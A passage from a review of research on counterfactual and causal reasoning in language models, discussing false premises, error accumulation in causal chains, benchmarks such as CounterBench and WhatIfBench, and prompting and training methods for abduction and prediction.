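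Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on questions whose premise changed one fact. In a third of the questions, the premise changed the first link of the chain, as in "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?" In another third, it changed the second link, as in the Eiffel Tower question. In the rest, the premise was irrelevant. For example, one supposed that New York is in Canada and then asked where the Eiffel Tower stands.

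The transformers first learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. This always works when the premise changes the second link, because the answer to the Eiffel Tower question is then the country in the premise. With more training, even their score on these questions fell. They never did well with irrelevant premises, where they only had to give the same answer as before fine-tuning. They lost the ability to use facts they had already learned while learning to accept premises.

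Further training does not always cause this damage. Yamin and colleagues also fine-tuned a transformer to write out both links of a chain, with no false premise, and it reached 100% accuracy. They suggest that learning to override stored facts makes a network more likely to forget them. Another part of the explanation is that copying the premise is easier to learn than working out when it matters. When the researchers instead mixed the altered questions into the original training, accuracy on all three kinds of question approached 100%, though they warn that this can harm performance on factual tasks.

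The small transformers followed premises that they should have ignored, while GPT-4o made the opposite error. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to commercial models being trained for accuracy.

### Valid arguments with false conclusions

Logic puzzles avoid the question of what else stays true under a counterfactual premise, because the solver only has to say whether a conclusion follows. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) built 1,800 arguments from facts such as "all Siamese are cats", half of them reversed into falsehoods such as "all cats are Siamese". They tested 11 models on these arguments and on five existing datasets, telling the models to reason only from the premises and ignore factual correctness.

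On valid arguments, the models scored 72% when the conclusion was true in the real world and 58% when it was false. A bias toward rejecting false conclusions lowers accuracy on valid arguments, where rejection is always wrong, but would raise it on invalid ones.

The gap hardly changed when Joishy and colleagues lengthened the arguments with extra steps, whereas in base-9 addition longer problems widened it. The steady gap suggests that the models judged an argument partly by whether its conclusion was believable, rather than gradually losing the premise. The gap depended more on the argument's form than on its length. It was small for "if A then B; A; therefore B" and about 32 points for "A or B; not A; therefore B".

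Joishy and colleagues then split the task into two steps, in which the model first classified a statement as factually believable or not, then evaluated the argument. The gap fell from 14 points to 7, and overall accuracy rose by 4 points. The benefit disappeared when they put both requests into a single prompt.

### Policies with surprising effects

Real findings can run against intuition too. When some daycare centres introduced fines for parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, turned 40 published policy studies into questions and sorted them by whether the finding was obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. On 26 of them, the model had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, so guessing would score 33%. These are the scores on those 26 and on the eight counter-intuitive ones among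 them:

| Model | All 26 cases (%) | Counter-intuitive cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7 | 43.2 |

Averaged over all models and prompts, accuracy was 68.2% on obvious cases and 69% on counter-intuitive ones. Only GPT-4.1 did worse on the counter-intuitive cases. Asking models to think step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 points on obvious cases but only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. The paper's hypothesis is that the reasoning starts from the intuitive answer and only partly moves away from it. These results are suggestive at best, because there were only eight counter-intuitive cases and human judges showed only fair agreement about which findings are surprising.

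A few cases were too hard for most models. The models answered the question about daycare fines correctly in 39% of trials, although it is based on a famous study. Taking the majority of ten answers barely helped with counter-intuitive cases, so the models were repeating their errors.

"A Fine Is a Price" found that parents picked up their children late more often after day-care centers introduced a fine for lateness. To work out how punctual the parents would have been without the fine, the only intervention needed is to remove it. A language model that predicts more lateness has usually done this correctly but has the wrong equation for how parents respond to the fine. The error is therefore probably in its causal model rather than in the intervention, and a person who had never heard of the study could make the same one.

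### Unable to set knowledge aside, or suspecting a mistake

A model might drop a strange premise because it cannot set aside facts from its training, or because it treats the premise as the user's mistake and answers a corrected question. Correcting the premise is often helpful, as when a user asks why Einstein refused the Nobel Prize, which he in fact accepted. Some premises also deserve an objection. *Better Think Thrice* gives the example "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" Because 6 is 2 times 3, a solver cannot make it prime and keep the rest of arithmetic.

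In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known puzzles and competition problems so that the usual solution no longer worked. Some reasoning models explicitly described the changes as possible mistakes. In one prompt, the researchers specified that the puzzle was *not* the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but a model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In another, they described a pair of rabbits as permanently infertile, and a model changed this to "temporarily" so that it could use the familiar sequence for breeding rabbits.

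Jang and colleagues also counted how often a model's early reasoning reflected the altered condition. On altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, this happened in 81.8% of responses from the reasoning model QwQ-32B and 75.6% of responses from Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size without long reasoning. Of the responses that reflected the condition, 49.2% of QwQ-32B's were correct, compared with 59.1% of Qwen2.5-32B's. The margins of error are wide, and some of the wrong answers may be ordinary mathematical mistakes, but there is no evidence here that noticing a condition more often leads a model to follow it more.

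Models don't seem to fail mainly because they suspect the premise is a mistake. If they did, telling them the premise is deliberate should solve the problem. Joishy and colleagues came close to doing this by instructing models to ignore factual correctness, and a gap of 14 points remained. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 questions that treated odd assumptions as intended also did little for the contradictory ones. Suspicion doesn't explain errors in base-9 addition either, since GPT-4 passed the check on the base and nothing about the request looks like a typo.

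Models readily drop what they know when a user presents a falsehood as fact, so a strict inability to set knowledge aside doesn't explain the errors either. When one of He's prompts mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, accuracy on the three-way questions fell from 72% to 34.2%. The two-part version of the logic task also halved the gap, which would have been impossible if the models couldn't ignore their knowledge. Suspicion could explain that improvement, because the model gets to point out that the statement is false, and when the user carries on anyway, this confirms that the falsehood is deliberate.

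Replacing Paris and the Eiffel Tower with made-up names, and supplying the facts about them in the prompt, does not distinguish between the two explanations, because it removes both the stored knowledge and the reason for suspicion. If the errors vanish, knowledge was involved in some way. GPT-5.5 scores about the same across CLadder's different kinds of story, which is weak evidence that neither kind of interference affects newer models much.

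Rewording the premise is more informative. A tester could ask the Eiffel Tower question as is, then with a sentence stating that the premise is deliberately false, and then with invented names. If the added sentence raises the score to the level for invented names, the model had treated the premise as a mistake. If the score does not change, the model could not keep to the premise when it conflicted with facts learned in training.

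## Errors in prediction

After making the change, a solver must recompute every variable downstream of it, each one after its causes. Everything else stays as it was, including the hidden values from abduction.

*ScratchWorld* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) illustrates the task with a game. Pressing the right arrow moves a basket 40 steps, but the edge of the screen stops it at x = 240. If the basket touches a falling apple, the score rises by 1 and a penguin changes costume. The basket was at x = 208 and the score was 7 when the player pressed the arrow once. What would have happened if the basket had been at x = 100?

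| | What happened | Had the basket been at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Basket after the move | 240 | 140 |
| Apple | caught | not caught |
| Score | 8 | 7 |
| Penguin | new costume | old costume |

A solver typically goes wrong here in one of three ways. It can skip a link, for example by reasoning that pressing the arrow changes the costume and leaving out the apple. It can keep a stale value, such as the score of 8 from the actual case. Or it can make an arithmetic error, such as putting the basket at 130. The solver also has to keep the apple where it was, because dropping a new one somewhere else would describe another round of the game.

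### How errors accumulate

A solver that gets each link in a causal chain right 95% of the time gets all of a ten-link chain right with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the general rule that if each of n links fails with probability ε, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n. The chance equals this limit when the errors are independent and the solver never corrects one. With a 5% chance of error per link, a solver that can tolerate a 10% chance of a wrong answer should stop after two links.

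With yes-or-no variables, mistakes can cancel. Suppose each of ten events occurs exactly when the one before it does, and a solver independently flips each value 5% of the time. The final answer is right whenever the number of flips is even, which has probability (1 + 0.9^10) / 2, or about 67%. As the chain gets longer, this falls towards 50% instead of 0. A score near 50% on yes-or-no questions can therefore come from occasional errors over a long chain or from guessing.

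Real models do not follow this formula closely. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave seven models algebra problems with one to twelve steps, each depending on the one before. GPT-4o mini solved every problem with up to four steps and none with five or more, and all seven models scored zero on the longest problems. The models must make more errors per step as problems get longer. The paper attributes the collapse to a compounding error of about 5% per step, but that rate would still leave 77% of answers correct after five steps and 54% after twelve. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) found evidence of such an increase in Qwen2.5 on three other tasks, where a few types of error became more common as the number of steps grew and the rest stayed about as frequent.

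Length alone does not cause the failures, though. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 open-weight models chains of rules with made-up names, such as "if A then B; if B then C", and asked whether the last item was true. Most models scored at or near 100% on chains of 64 links, and 14 still scored at least 95% on chains of 128. A model that solves 95% of 128-link chains gets fewer than one link in 2,000 wrong.

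The correct answer to every chain was "True", so a model could pass the test without following the links. In a second test, Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted a link in the middle of a chain, and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The seven models trained to give short answers scored zero or almost zero, usually because they still answered "True". A model that always answered "True" would get nearly the same scores as these seven on both tests. The models that write reasoning traces detected the contradiction more often, so their scores on the plain chains are better evidence that they followed the links.

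### Running a program by hand

Answering a counterfactual about a program takes more than following a plain chain, because the solver has to check conditions and update several variables at once. Lin and Zhang turned programs written in Scratch, the block-based language of the basket game, into prediction problems and ran each program to get the correct answers. The seven models tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, received a table of the program's current state and an action, and had to list what would change without running code.

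The score is an F1 that counts only the changes. In one version of the basket game, pressing the arrow changes 6 of the 496 values that describe the game, so a solver that copies the old state gets 98.8% of the values right. On problems built to isolate single mechanisms, the models scored between 0% and 30% when the program was hidden. When the prompt included the program, they scored between 41.9% and 55.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest.

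The scores with the program visible are the better measure of prediction, since the model has both the equations and the starting values. Scoring only the variables and ignoring their values would have raised the scores by at most 6.1 points, so the models rarely found the right variable and then gave it the wrong value. They mostly left out changes or invented ones, so skipped links and stale values mattered more than arithmetic errors. These scores come from only 17 problems, which is too few to rank the models.

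A stale value can also cause more errors later. In the basket game, the apples speed up once the score reaches 10. A solver that misses one catch has the wrong score from then on, and eventually simulates the game at the wrong speed. Over twenty actions, accuracy on hidden parts of the state, such as the score, fell about twice as fast as accuracy on the whole state.

Lin and Zhang also included some counterfactual changes that did not affect the outcome. Models that were better at predicting a changed outcome tended to be worse at recognising when the outcome would stay the same. A test with only questions where the outcome changes would therefore favour models that predict a change even when there is none.

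### CounterBench: long chains of made-up causes

CounterBench, the set of yes-or-no questions by Chen and colleagues, tests prediction over chains of five to nine events. It has 240 questions at each length, and half of all the answers are "yes". The questions are of five types. In basic questions the solver removes one event, in joint questions two, and in nested questions one and then another, assuming the first is already gone. Conditional questions add an observation, and backdoor questions include an event that influences both the changed event and the outcome.

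Chen and colleagues tested ten models, first with the plain question and then with CausalCoT, the staged prompt from CLadder. These are the scores for the eight that were trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Plain question (%) | CausalCoT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.6 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 75.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6 | 59.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.8 | 64.2 |
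| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 74.2 |

GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B gave the same answer to every question in four of the five types, so they scored 50% without attempting the problem. Chen and colleagues conclude that CausalCoT does not significantly improve counterfactual reasoning, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each gained more than 20 points with it. Accuracy with CausalCoT fell as the number of events grew, as we would expect if errors accumulate.

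Chen and colleagues sorted a sample of 50 errors that models made with CausalCoT. In 86% of them, the model extracted the causal relationships correctly but worked out the wrong value for the final event. In 12%, it got the relationships wrong, and in 2% it contradicted its own result. They conclude that models fail when an inference has many steps, and they propose a search method, CoIn, to guide the models.

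The 86% does not measure prediction errors alone, because the category covers everything between reading the rules and stating the answer. One of the examples that Chen and colleagues print asks whether Wrox would occur without Nuv and Splee:

| Event | Rule | Correct | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Druk | occurs if Nuv does | no | no |
| Plog | occurs if Druk does *not* | yes | no |
| Skrim | occurs if Plog does | yes | no |
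| Zimb | occurs if Skrim or Druk does | yes | no |
| Yurd | occurs if Zimb does | yes | no |
| Wrox | occurs if Yurd does | yes | no |

The model lost the "not" in the rule for Plog, which made every later value wrong. It had first rewritten the rules as arrows, and "Druk → Plog" does not record the "not". The arrows were accurate, so the error probably counts as wrong inference, although the model used the wrong equation. A stale value would have gone unnoticed here. If Nuv occurred in the actual case, Druk would cause Zimb and Wrox would occur, so a solver that never recomputed Wrox would also answer "yes".

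*FLEx* (2026) includes another wrong answer to a CounterBench question. Blorn causes Fizo, either of them causes Plim, and a chain leads from Plim to Jext. Plim occurred, and the question is whether Jext would have occurred without Fizo. Unlike most CounterBench questions, this one needs abduction. Plim could not have occurred without Blorn, so Blorn occurred and would still have caused Plim. The model correctly inferred Blorn, but then reasoned that Blorn would still cause Fizo, which undoes the intervention. It concluded that Jext would still occur, but answered "no". By the definitions of Chen and colleagues, this is a wrong conclusion, because the model reached the right value and then contradicted it, but that label does not cover the error in intervention.

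#### Conflicting scores for newer models

Studies of newer models report very different scores on CounterBench. Clarke and colleagues found that every GPT model they tested scored near 50%, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning. But Wang and colleagues, who compared CounterBench with WhatIfBench, report 83.57% for GPT-5.5, 85.71% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and at least 76% for the other four models they tested. These percentages do not match any whole number of correct answers out of 1,200, which suggests that Wang and colleagues used only some of the questions or averaged the results differently.

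The human results suggest another possible reason for the conflict. After working through practice examples and receiving detailed guidelines on how to reason about the questions, two doctoral students who specialise in causal inference answered 200 of them with an average accuracy of 97.75%. This shows that people can apply the rules consistently once they know how to read them, but the questions may still be unclear to someone without the guidelines. A prompt that conveys the intended reading could raise a model's score without improving its ability to follow a chain.

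### WhatIfBench: predictions without an answer key

Open-ended questions have no single correct outcome, so a grader has to judge the reasoning instead. Wang and colleagues collected 611 candidate questions for WhatIfBench and kept 220. Of these, 113 concern science and technology, 79 concern history and society, and 28 combine the two. Each model answered in ordinary prose.

The language model GPT-5.4 then turned each answer into a graph. It split the text into claims and drew an arrow wherever the answer presented one claim as causing, enabling or leading to another. For the smartphone question, an answer might contain an arrow from "few people own smartphones" to "mobile internet spreads slowly". It judged each arrow separately and accepted it only if the answer explicitly supported that link in that direction. The process score is the percentage of arrows GPT-5.4 accepted.

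GPT-5.4 also gave each answer a rubric score, based on criteria written for that question. Each criterion gets 1 to 10 points, and the total becomes a percentage. The final score is the average of the process and rubric scores. The last two columns of the table show how many of the answers with a final score below 60 contained each fault.

| Model | Process score | Rubric score | Final score | Unsupported causal link (%) | Premise drift (%) |
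|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 | 49.3 | 14.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 | 60.6 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 | 61.9 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 | 70.3 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 | 59.9 | 38.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 | 66.5 | 38.6 |

The most common fault in every model's weak answers was an unsupported causal link, where the answer asserts a consequence without explaining how the premise leads to it. This is the open-ended version of a skipped link. Premise drift, where the answer slips back towards the real world, is closer to an error in intervention. Wang and colleagues also labelled 37% to 55% of the weak answers as having chains that broke off.

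These percentages are shares of weak answers only, so they understate the differences between models, because stronger models have fewer weak answers. The figures are consistent with 69 weak answers out of 220 for GPT-5.5 and 158 out of 220 for GLM-5.1. On those counts, at least 15% of all answers from GPT-5.5 and at least 48% from GLM-5.1 contain an unsupported link. For premise drift, the shares are at least 5% and 28%.

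The selection of answers also favours some faults over others. The process score, which makes up half of the final score, directly measures unsupported links, so answers with many such links are more likely to score below 60.

#### What the scores measure

An answer can get a high process score while being wrong about the world, because the score measures whether the answer supports its own claims. For example, if an answer clearly explains that phone companies would have gone back to the telegraph because people disliked screens, that causal arrow counts as supported. The rubric score penalises factual errors, but for some historical questions it also requires backtracking, which means explaining what earlier change would have made the premise possible. In the worked example, the model was asked to suppose that American women flew as combat pilots in the Second World War. It described likely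 effects on the war and on women's rights, but got 3 out of 10 on the first criterion because it did not backtrack. A solver that follows Pearl's definition and simply sets the premise to true would lose points on this criterion even if its predictions were sound.

Some of the unsupported links may come from the parser rather than the answer. Three people checked a sample of the graphs and judged 88.7% to 92.3% of the arrows valid. The correlation between GPT-5.4's final scores and human scores was 0.833, compared with 0.937 between the human graders.

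The judge, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, so it might favour that model's answers for their familiar style. Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating the evaluation with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, and the final scores changed by 0.63 points on average and 1.57 at most. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher with the new judge (65.06) and Claude Opus 4.7 slightly lower (58.90), so neither judge appeared to favour its own company's model. The two judges could still share a bias, such as a preference for a certain kind of explanation.

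Longer answers did not score noticeably higher. Asking GPT-5.5 for long or short answers changed its final score by less than a point. An answer that only restated the question scored 6.04.

### An early study of news events

The idea that prediction is the weak point goes back at least to Gendron, Rožanec and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models*. They had a language model read a news article, list its events as variables, and draw a causal graph that included guesses at hidden causes. They then changed an event and asked the model to infer each affected variable from its direct causes alone.

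One article described how the pandemic and an oil price war had affected Malaysia's economy in 2020. Gendron and colleagues supposed instead that the pandemic had been mild and that the government had not changed. GPT-4o predicted that the main share index would have been 1,580 rather than about 1,281, and LLaMA-3.1 predicted 1,500. The models disagreed about whether the pandemic might soon end, which was the hidden cause, but made similar predictions. Nobody can check either prediction, so the news articles were only a demonstration.

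On CLadder's counterfactual questions, which have known answers, GPT-4o scored 52.26% when it drew the causal graph itself and 60.53% when it received the correct graph. Because the correct graph helped so little, Gendron and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was prediction, the step of calculating each variable from its causes. In their example, either drinking coffee or an unnamed factor causes a high salary. GPT-4o was asked whether an employee would have a high salary if they drank coffee while the other factor was inactive. It answered "low" because it treated "or" as "and".

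The questions gave the value of the unnamed factor, so the models had little or nothing to infer by abduction. The experiment can therefore show that prediction is difficult, but not that it is harder than abduction. The result is also out of date for the strongest models, since GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning now scores 93.4% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals.

### Why studies disagree about the weakest step

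Studies blame different steps largely because they hide different things from the solver.

| Study | What the prompt gives | What the solver has to work out | Main difficulty reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vashishtha and colleagues | The program and one observed run | The hidden number, then the new output | Abduction |
| Yang and colleagues | Correct results of earlier stages | Mediators and outcomes | Unstated variables |
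| Chen and colleagues | All the rules | The values along a long chain | Inference with many steps |
| Gendron and colleagues | All the rules and the hidden cause | A short yes-or-no calculation | Prediction |
| Wang and colleagues | Only the premise | The causal model and all the consequences | Unsupported causal links |

Whether abduction or prediction is the weaker step also depends on the number of links in the calculation. Suppose a solver infers the hidden value correctly 75% of the time and gets each link right 95% of the time. With five links, it completes the prediction correctly 77% of the time, so abduction is the weaker step. With six links, that falls to 73.5%, so prediction is the weaker step, even though the solver's abilities are the same.

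No single study can therefore rank the steps for language models in general. A better test would present each problem in two versions, only one of which states the hidden value, as Vashishtha and colleagues do. It would also vary the number of causal links leading to the outcome. The drop in accuracy from short to long chains when the value is stated would then measure errors in prediction.

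## Prompting, tools and training aimed at a step

Researchers have tried to fix particular steps with prompts, code that a language model can run, and further training. Most of these methods name all three steps but mainly improve one. The overall gain rarely shows which one, so it helps to look at what each method changes and how well it works on unfamiliar problems.

### Prediction: working out each event in turn

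Chen and colleagues had found that most errors on CounterBench arose along the chain of inferences. Their remedy is CoIn, a prompt that takes a model through five phases:

1. Extraction: list the causal rules and the values that the question states.
2. Abduction: infer what else must be true for the observed facts to hold.
3. Intervention: replace the rules for the changed events with fixed values.
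4. Forward inference: pick an event whose causes all have known values, work out whether it occurs, and store the result. If a cause is still unknown, try another event. Continue until the target event has a value.
5. Backtracking validation: recompute every stored value from its rule and flag any that does not match.

Validation, the last phase, can catch errors in calculation but misses a rule that the model copied wrongly. In the question about Wrox, Plog occurs if Druk does not, and Druk does not occur. If a model stores "no" for Plog, recomputing the rule gives "yes" and exposes the error. But the model in that example had rewritten the rule as "Druk → Plog" and lost the "not", so recomputing from the arrow would give "no" again. CoIn's extraction phase uses the same arrow notation.

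With the CoIn prompt, DeepSeek-V3 scored 91.8% on CounterBench, Gemini 1.5 Flash 89.9%, Claude 3 Sonnet 89.8% and GPT-4o 89.4%. These scores are 14 to 31 points higher than with CausalCoT. GPT-3.5 scored only 58.9%, and two older models without instruction training scored 50% or less, so the prompt helps only models that can follow its instructions.

Most of the gain probably comes from better prediction. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved most on the basic questions, which need no abduction, rising from 72.4% to 98.4%. It remained weakest on the backdoor questions, which come closest to needing an inference about what happened, although its score there rose from 58.5% to 74.5%.

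Chen and colleagues also tested CoIn on CLadder's counterfactual questions with two Gemini 1.5 models. Accuracy was 79.0% with CoIn, 64.8% with CausalCoT and 64.2% with the plain question. CoIn's accuracy was about the same whether or not the stories contradicted common sense. Because CLadder's stories are worded differently from CounterBench's, CoIn's gains on CounterBench can't be explained entirely by the prompt conveying the intended reading of that benchmark's rules. Nobody knows yet whether CoIn helps recent reasoning models, which often check their intermediate results without being prompted.

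### Abduction in a prompt: finding the step that caused a failure

Some systems divide a task among several language-model agents, such as one that searches the web and another that writes code. When the task fails, a developer has to find the decisive mistake in a log that can run to 130 steps. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the counterfactual problem of finding the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed.

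Suppose a web agent takes a museum's opening hours from an outdated page and gives a wrong final answer. The prompt asks a language model to infer the hidden reason for the step (the agent assumed the page was current) and name the smallest correction (open the current page). The model then simulates the next three to five turns and judges whether the task would have succeeded.

This is a loose version of Pearl's procedure. Abduction keeps only the most probable hidden factor, like a solver that returns r = 2 and omits the other solutions, 5 and 8. Prediction is also a guess, because nobody reruns the agents from the corrected step.

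Weng and colleagues tested the prompt with gpt-oss-120b on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which experts had marked the decisive step. A program assembled the agents in 126 of the runs, and engineers designed the system used in the other 58. The table shows how often each version of the prompt found the marked step.

| Version of the prompt | Automatically assembled systems (%) | Hand-designed system (%) |
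|---|---|---|
| Asks directly for the mistake | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| All three steps | 47.5 | 29.3 |
| Without abduction | 41.1 | 20.7 |
| Without prediction | 40.3 | 17.2 |
| All three steps, but no step numbers in the log | 17.8 | not reported |

The full version of the three-step prompt puts a number in front of every turn in the log, and the last row shows the results without those numbers. The prompt still named the right agent about as often (64.3% of the time, against 65.4% with the numbers), but it found the right step barely more often than the direct question did. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in keeping track of positions in a long log. To see how much the causal steps add, researchers would also have to ask the direct question about a numbered log.

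The abduction step accounts for 6 points on the automatically assembled systems and 9 points on the hand-designed one, where 9 points is only five runs. Weng and colleagues also tested the prompt with and without a list of formal criteria for a root cause. On the hand-designed system, the two versions scored 20.3% and 23.1%, both well below the 29.3% in the table, so differences of this size may be noise. An AI system called DeepScientist did about 95% of the work on the paper, including the experiments and the writing, and the paper's human authors advise treating the findings with caution.

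*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) supports the point about numbering, arguing that success depends on how a run is represented and traversed as well as on the model that reads it.

The scoring has a problem too, because any of several corrections might have rescued a failed task, and analysts disagree about which step was the real mistake. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts annotated 289 failed runs, and their views differed in up to about 60% of cases. One analyst might expect the agents to search the web first, for example, while another accepts starting with code. A benchmark that accepts only one step per run will therefore mark some reasonable answers wrong. When the researchers sampled language models several times, the answers covered different experts' views.

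### Abduction by running a program

A language model that can run code doesn't need to infer a hidden value by reasoning if the value has a small range. It can try every possibility. For the program that returned 4 for x = 20, the following lines find every output it could have returned for x = 10:

```
answers = []
for r in range(2, 9):
    if program(20, r) == 4:
        answers.append(program(10, r))
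```

The loop tries r from 2 to 8. The "if" line performs abduction by keeping only the values that reproduce the observation. Changing 20 to 10 is the intervention, and running the program again is the prediction. The result is 4, 1 and 4, as in the earlier table. The computer avoids the usual prediction errors, such as skipping a link or keeping a stale value.

Even with three hidden variables that have seven possible values each, the search takes only a fraction of a second. It is infeasible with twenty such variables, which have about 8 × 10^16 combinations, or with a hidden quantity on a continuous scale, which has infinitely many possible values. The solver then has to use random sampling or algebra, as with Ravi's delivery fee. A solver also needs to know the range to search, which some prompts in the tests by Vashishtha and colleagues leave out.

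The remaining difficulty is writing the program. The prompts in these tests already contain the program, but a word problem has to be translated into one. A model that misreads Ravi's flat fee as a fee per tray will write code that runs without error and returns $648.78 instead of $646.28. For the headache question, the code would need the share of people who recover with or without aspirin, which a model can't work out from programming skill alone.

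In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B to translate the written description of the NIH Stroke Scale into an SCM in the form of a program. The scale rates functions such as movement and vision and adds up the points. They counted a program as correct if it passed their checks and had the same causal structure as a version they had verified by hand. The model succeeded in 20 of 100 attempts when it wrote the whole program at once, and in 52 of 100 when it added one variable at a time.

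Stronger models also make structural mistakes. When Astorga and colleagues asked GPT-5 to invent a connected SCM with 20 variables in one go, 50 of 100 programs were correct, and 44 had the wrong number of variables. Qwen2.5-7B got 5 right, and in 75 of its attempts some variables were not connected to the rest.

Chen and colleagues tested a related approach on CounterBench. The language model classifies the question, extracts the graph and the data, and passes them to one of ten causal inference tools. With the tools, all ten models scored between 47% and 53%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.8%, compared with 68.0% without them. Chen and colleagues had to rebuild the tools from a published description because the original code wasn't available, which may partly explain the low scores. We would also expect low scores if models passed the wrong inputs to the tools. For example, a tool that receives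 "Druk → Plog" without the "not" will give the wrong answer even though it calculates correctly.

### Abduction through training

Vashishtha and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models to infer hidden values without running code. They used only short if-else programs for training, then tested whether the skill carried over to other types of program and to word problems.

The first method, supervised fine-tuning, trained the small models to reproduce a stronger model's reasoning traces word by word. The stronger model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, attempted each of 5,500 problems up to eight times, stopping when it found the correct answer. About 89% of the traces ended in a completely correct answer.

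In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the small model learns from its own attempts. It tries each problem 24 times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if all its final outputs are correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If 6 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so training reinforces those 6 and discourages the other 18. If all 24 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem.

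These are the exact-match scores for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

| Training | Short if-else (familiar) | Long if-else | Three hidden variables | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Imitation | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |

Both methods worked well on familiar programs. In the training problems, several hidden values often fit the observation, and a model that stops at the first one earns no reward, so reinforcement learning directly penalises this common error in abduction. This seems to have reduced the share of partly correct answers. The model's F1 was 25 points higher than its exact-match score before training and 14 points higher afterwards.

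Imitation carried over poorly to programs with a different structure. The teacher model scored 63.1% on while loops, but the student model fell to 2.1%, presumably because it was trained only on traces about if-else programs. Vashishtha and colleagues say that imitation made performance worse in most cases where the underlying structure was new. Their scores for programs don't quite support this, because imitation raised exact match on three hidden variables at all three model sizes.

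Reinforcement learning raised scores on every type of program and at every model size, but the gains on new structures were modest. On while loops, the trained 7B model got 8.1% right, compared with 9.0% for the untrained 72B model and 74.4% for o4-mini. The trained 3B model did better than the trained 7B model, with 10.5%.

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, is an exception on familiar programs, where imitation brought it to 44.4% and reinforcement learning only to 20.2%. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, depends on the model's own successes, which were rare at first. A model that is right 5.3% of the time would fail all 24 attempts on about 27% of problems, even if all the problems were equally hard, and would learn nothing from those problems. The same calculation gives about 3% for the 7B model.

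Reinforcement learning on programs also improved all three models on word problems like the catering bill, and imitation did not. This is the best evidence that the models learned something general, but it does not prove better abduction, because some of these problems have shortcuts.

Vashishtha and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to calculation. The judge gave the models trained by reinforcement learning the highest ratings for planning on every type of program, but their execution ratings fell sharply on while loops and on programs with three hidden variables. The planning ratings may partly reflect style because of the judge's rubric. Training also capped responses at 2,000 tokens, compared with 16,000 in the test. A model that learned to be brief may struggle to write out long loops, where a solver has to try several values of r.

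### Training on causal models that grow

The programs of Vashishtha and colleagues come from a small set of templates. In CauSim, a language model writes the SCMs itself, which makes it possible to train on larger and larger ones. Each SCM is a Python program that starts with one variable and gains one at a time, in four stages:

1. Specification: the language model writes the starting program.
2. Planning: it sees a short summary of each existing variable and proposes a new one with its own hidden input. It also chooses which variables the new one depends on and which will depend on it.
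3. Execution: it writes the equation for the new variable and revises the equations of the variables directly affected.
4. Verification: a program checks that the SCM still runs and that its arrows do not form a loop.

For example, to insert heart rate between a drug's dose and blood pressure, the model writes an equation for heart rate and changes the one for blood pressure. It doesn't need the rest of the code, so this approach scales better than writing all the code at once.

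The correct answers come from running the SCM. For counterfactual questions, CauSim tries combinations of hidden values up to a fixed limit, keeps those that match the observation, and runs the changed program with each one. This is the same loop as above, but its output is a training label instead of an answer for the user.

Astorga and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on SCMs whose variables had meaningless four-letter names. The model attempted the questions and then trained on its own correct attempts, starting with small SCMs and moving on to larger ones. This order worked better than training only on easy or only on hard SCMs. They then tested the model on medical SCMs described in ordinary language. These are its scores on counterfactual questions, in percent:

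| Variables in the SCM | No training | Trained on descriptions | Trained on code | Trained on code, then descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 38 | 53 | 48 |
| 3 | 14 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
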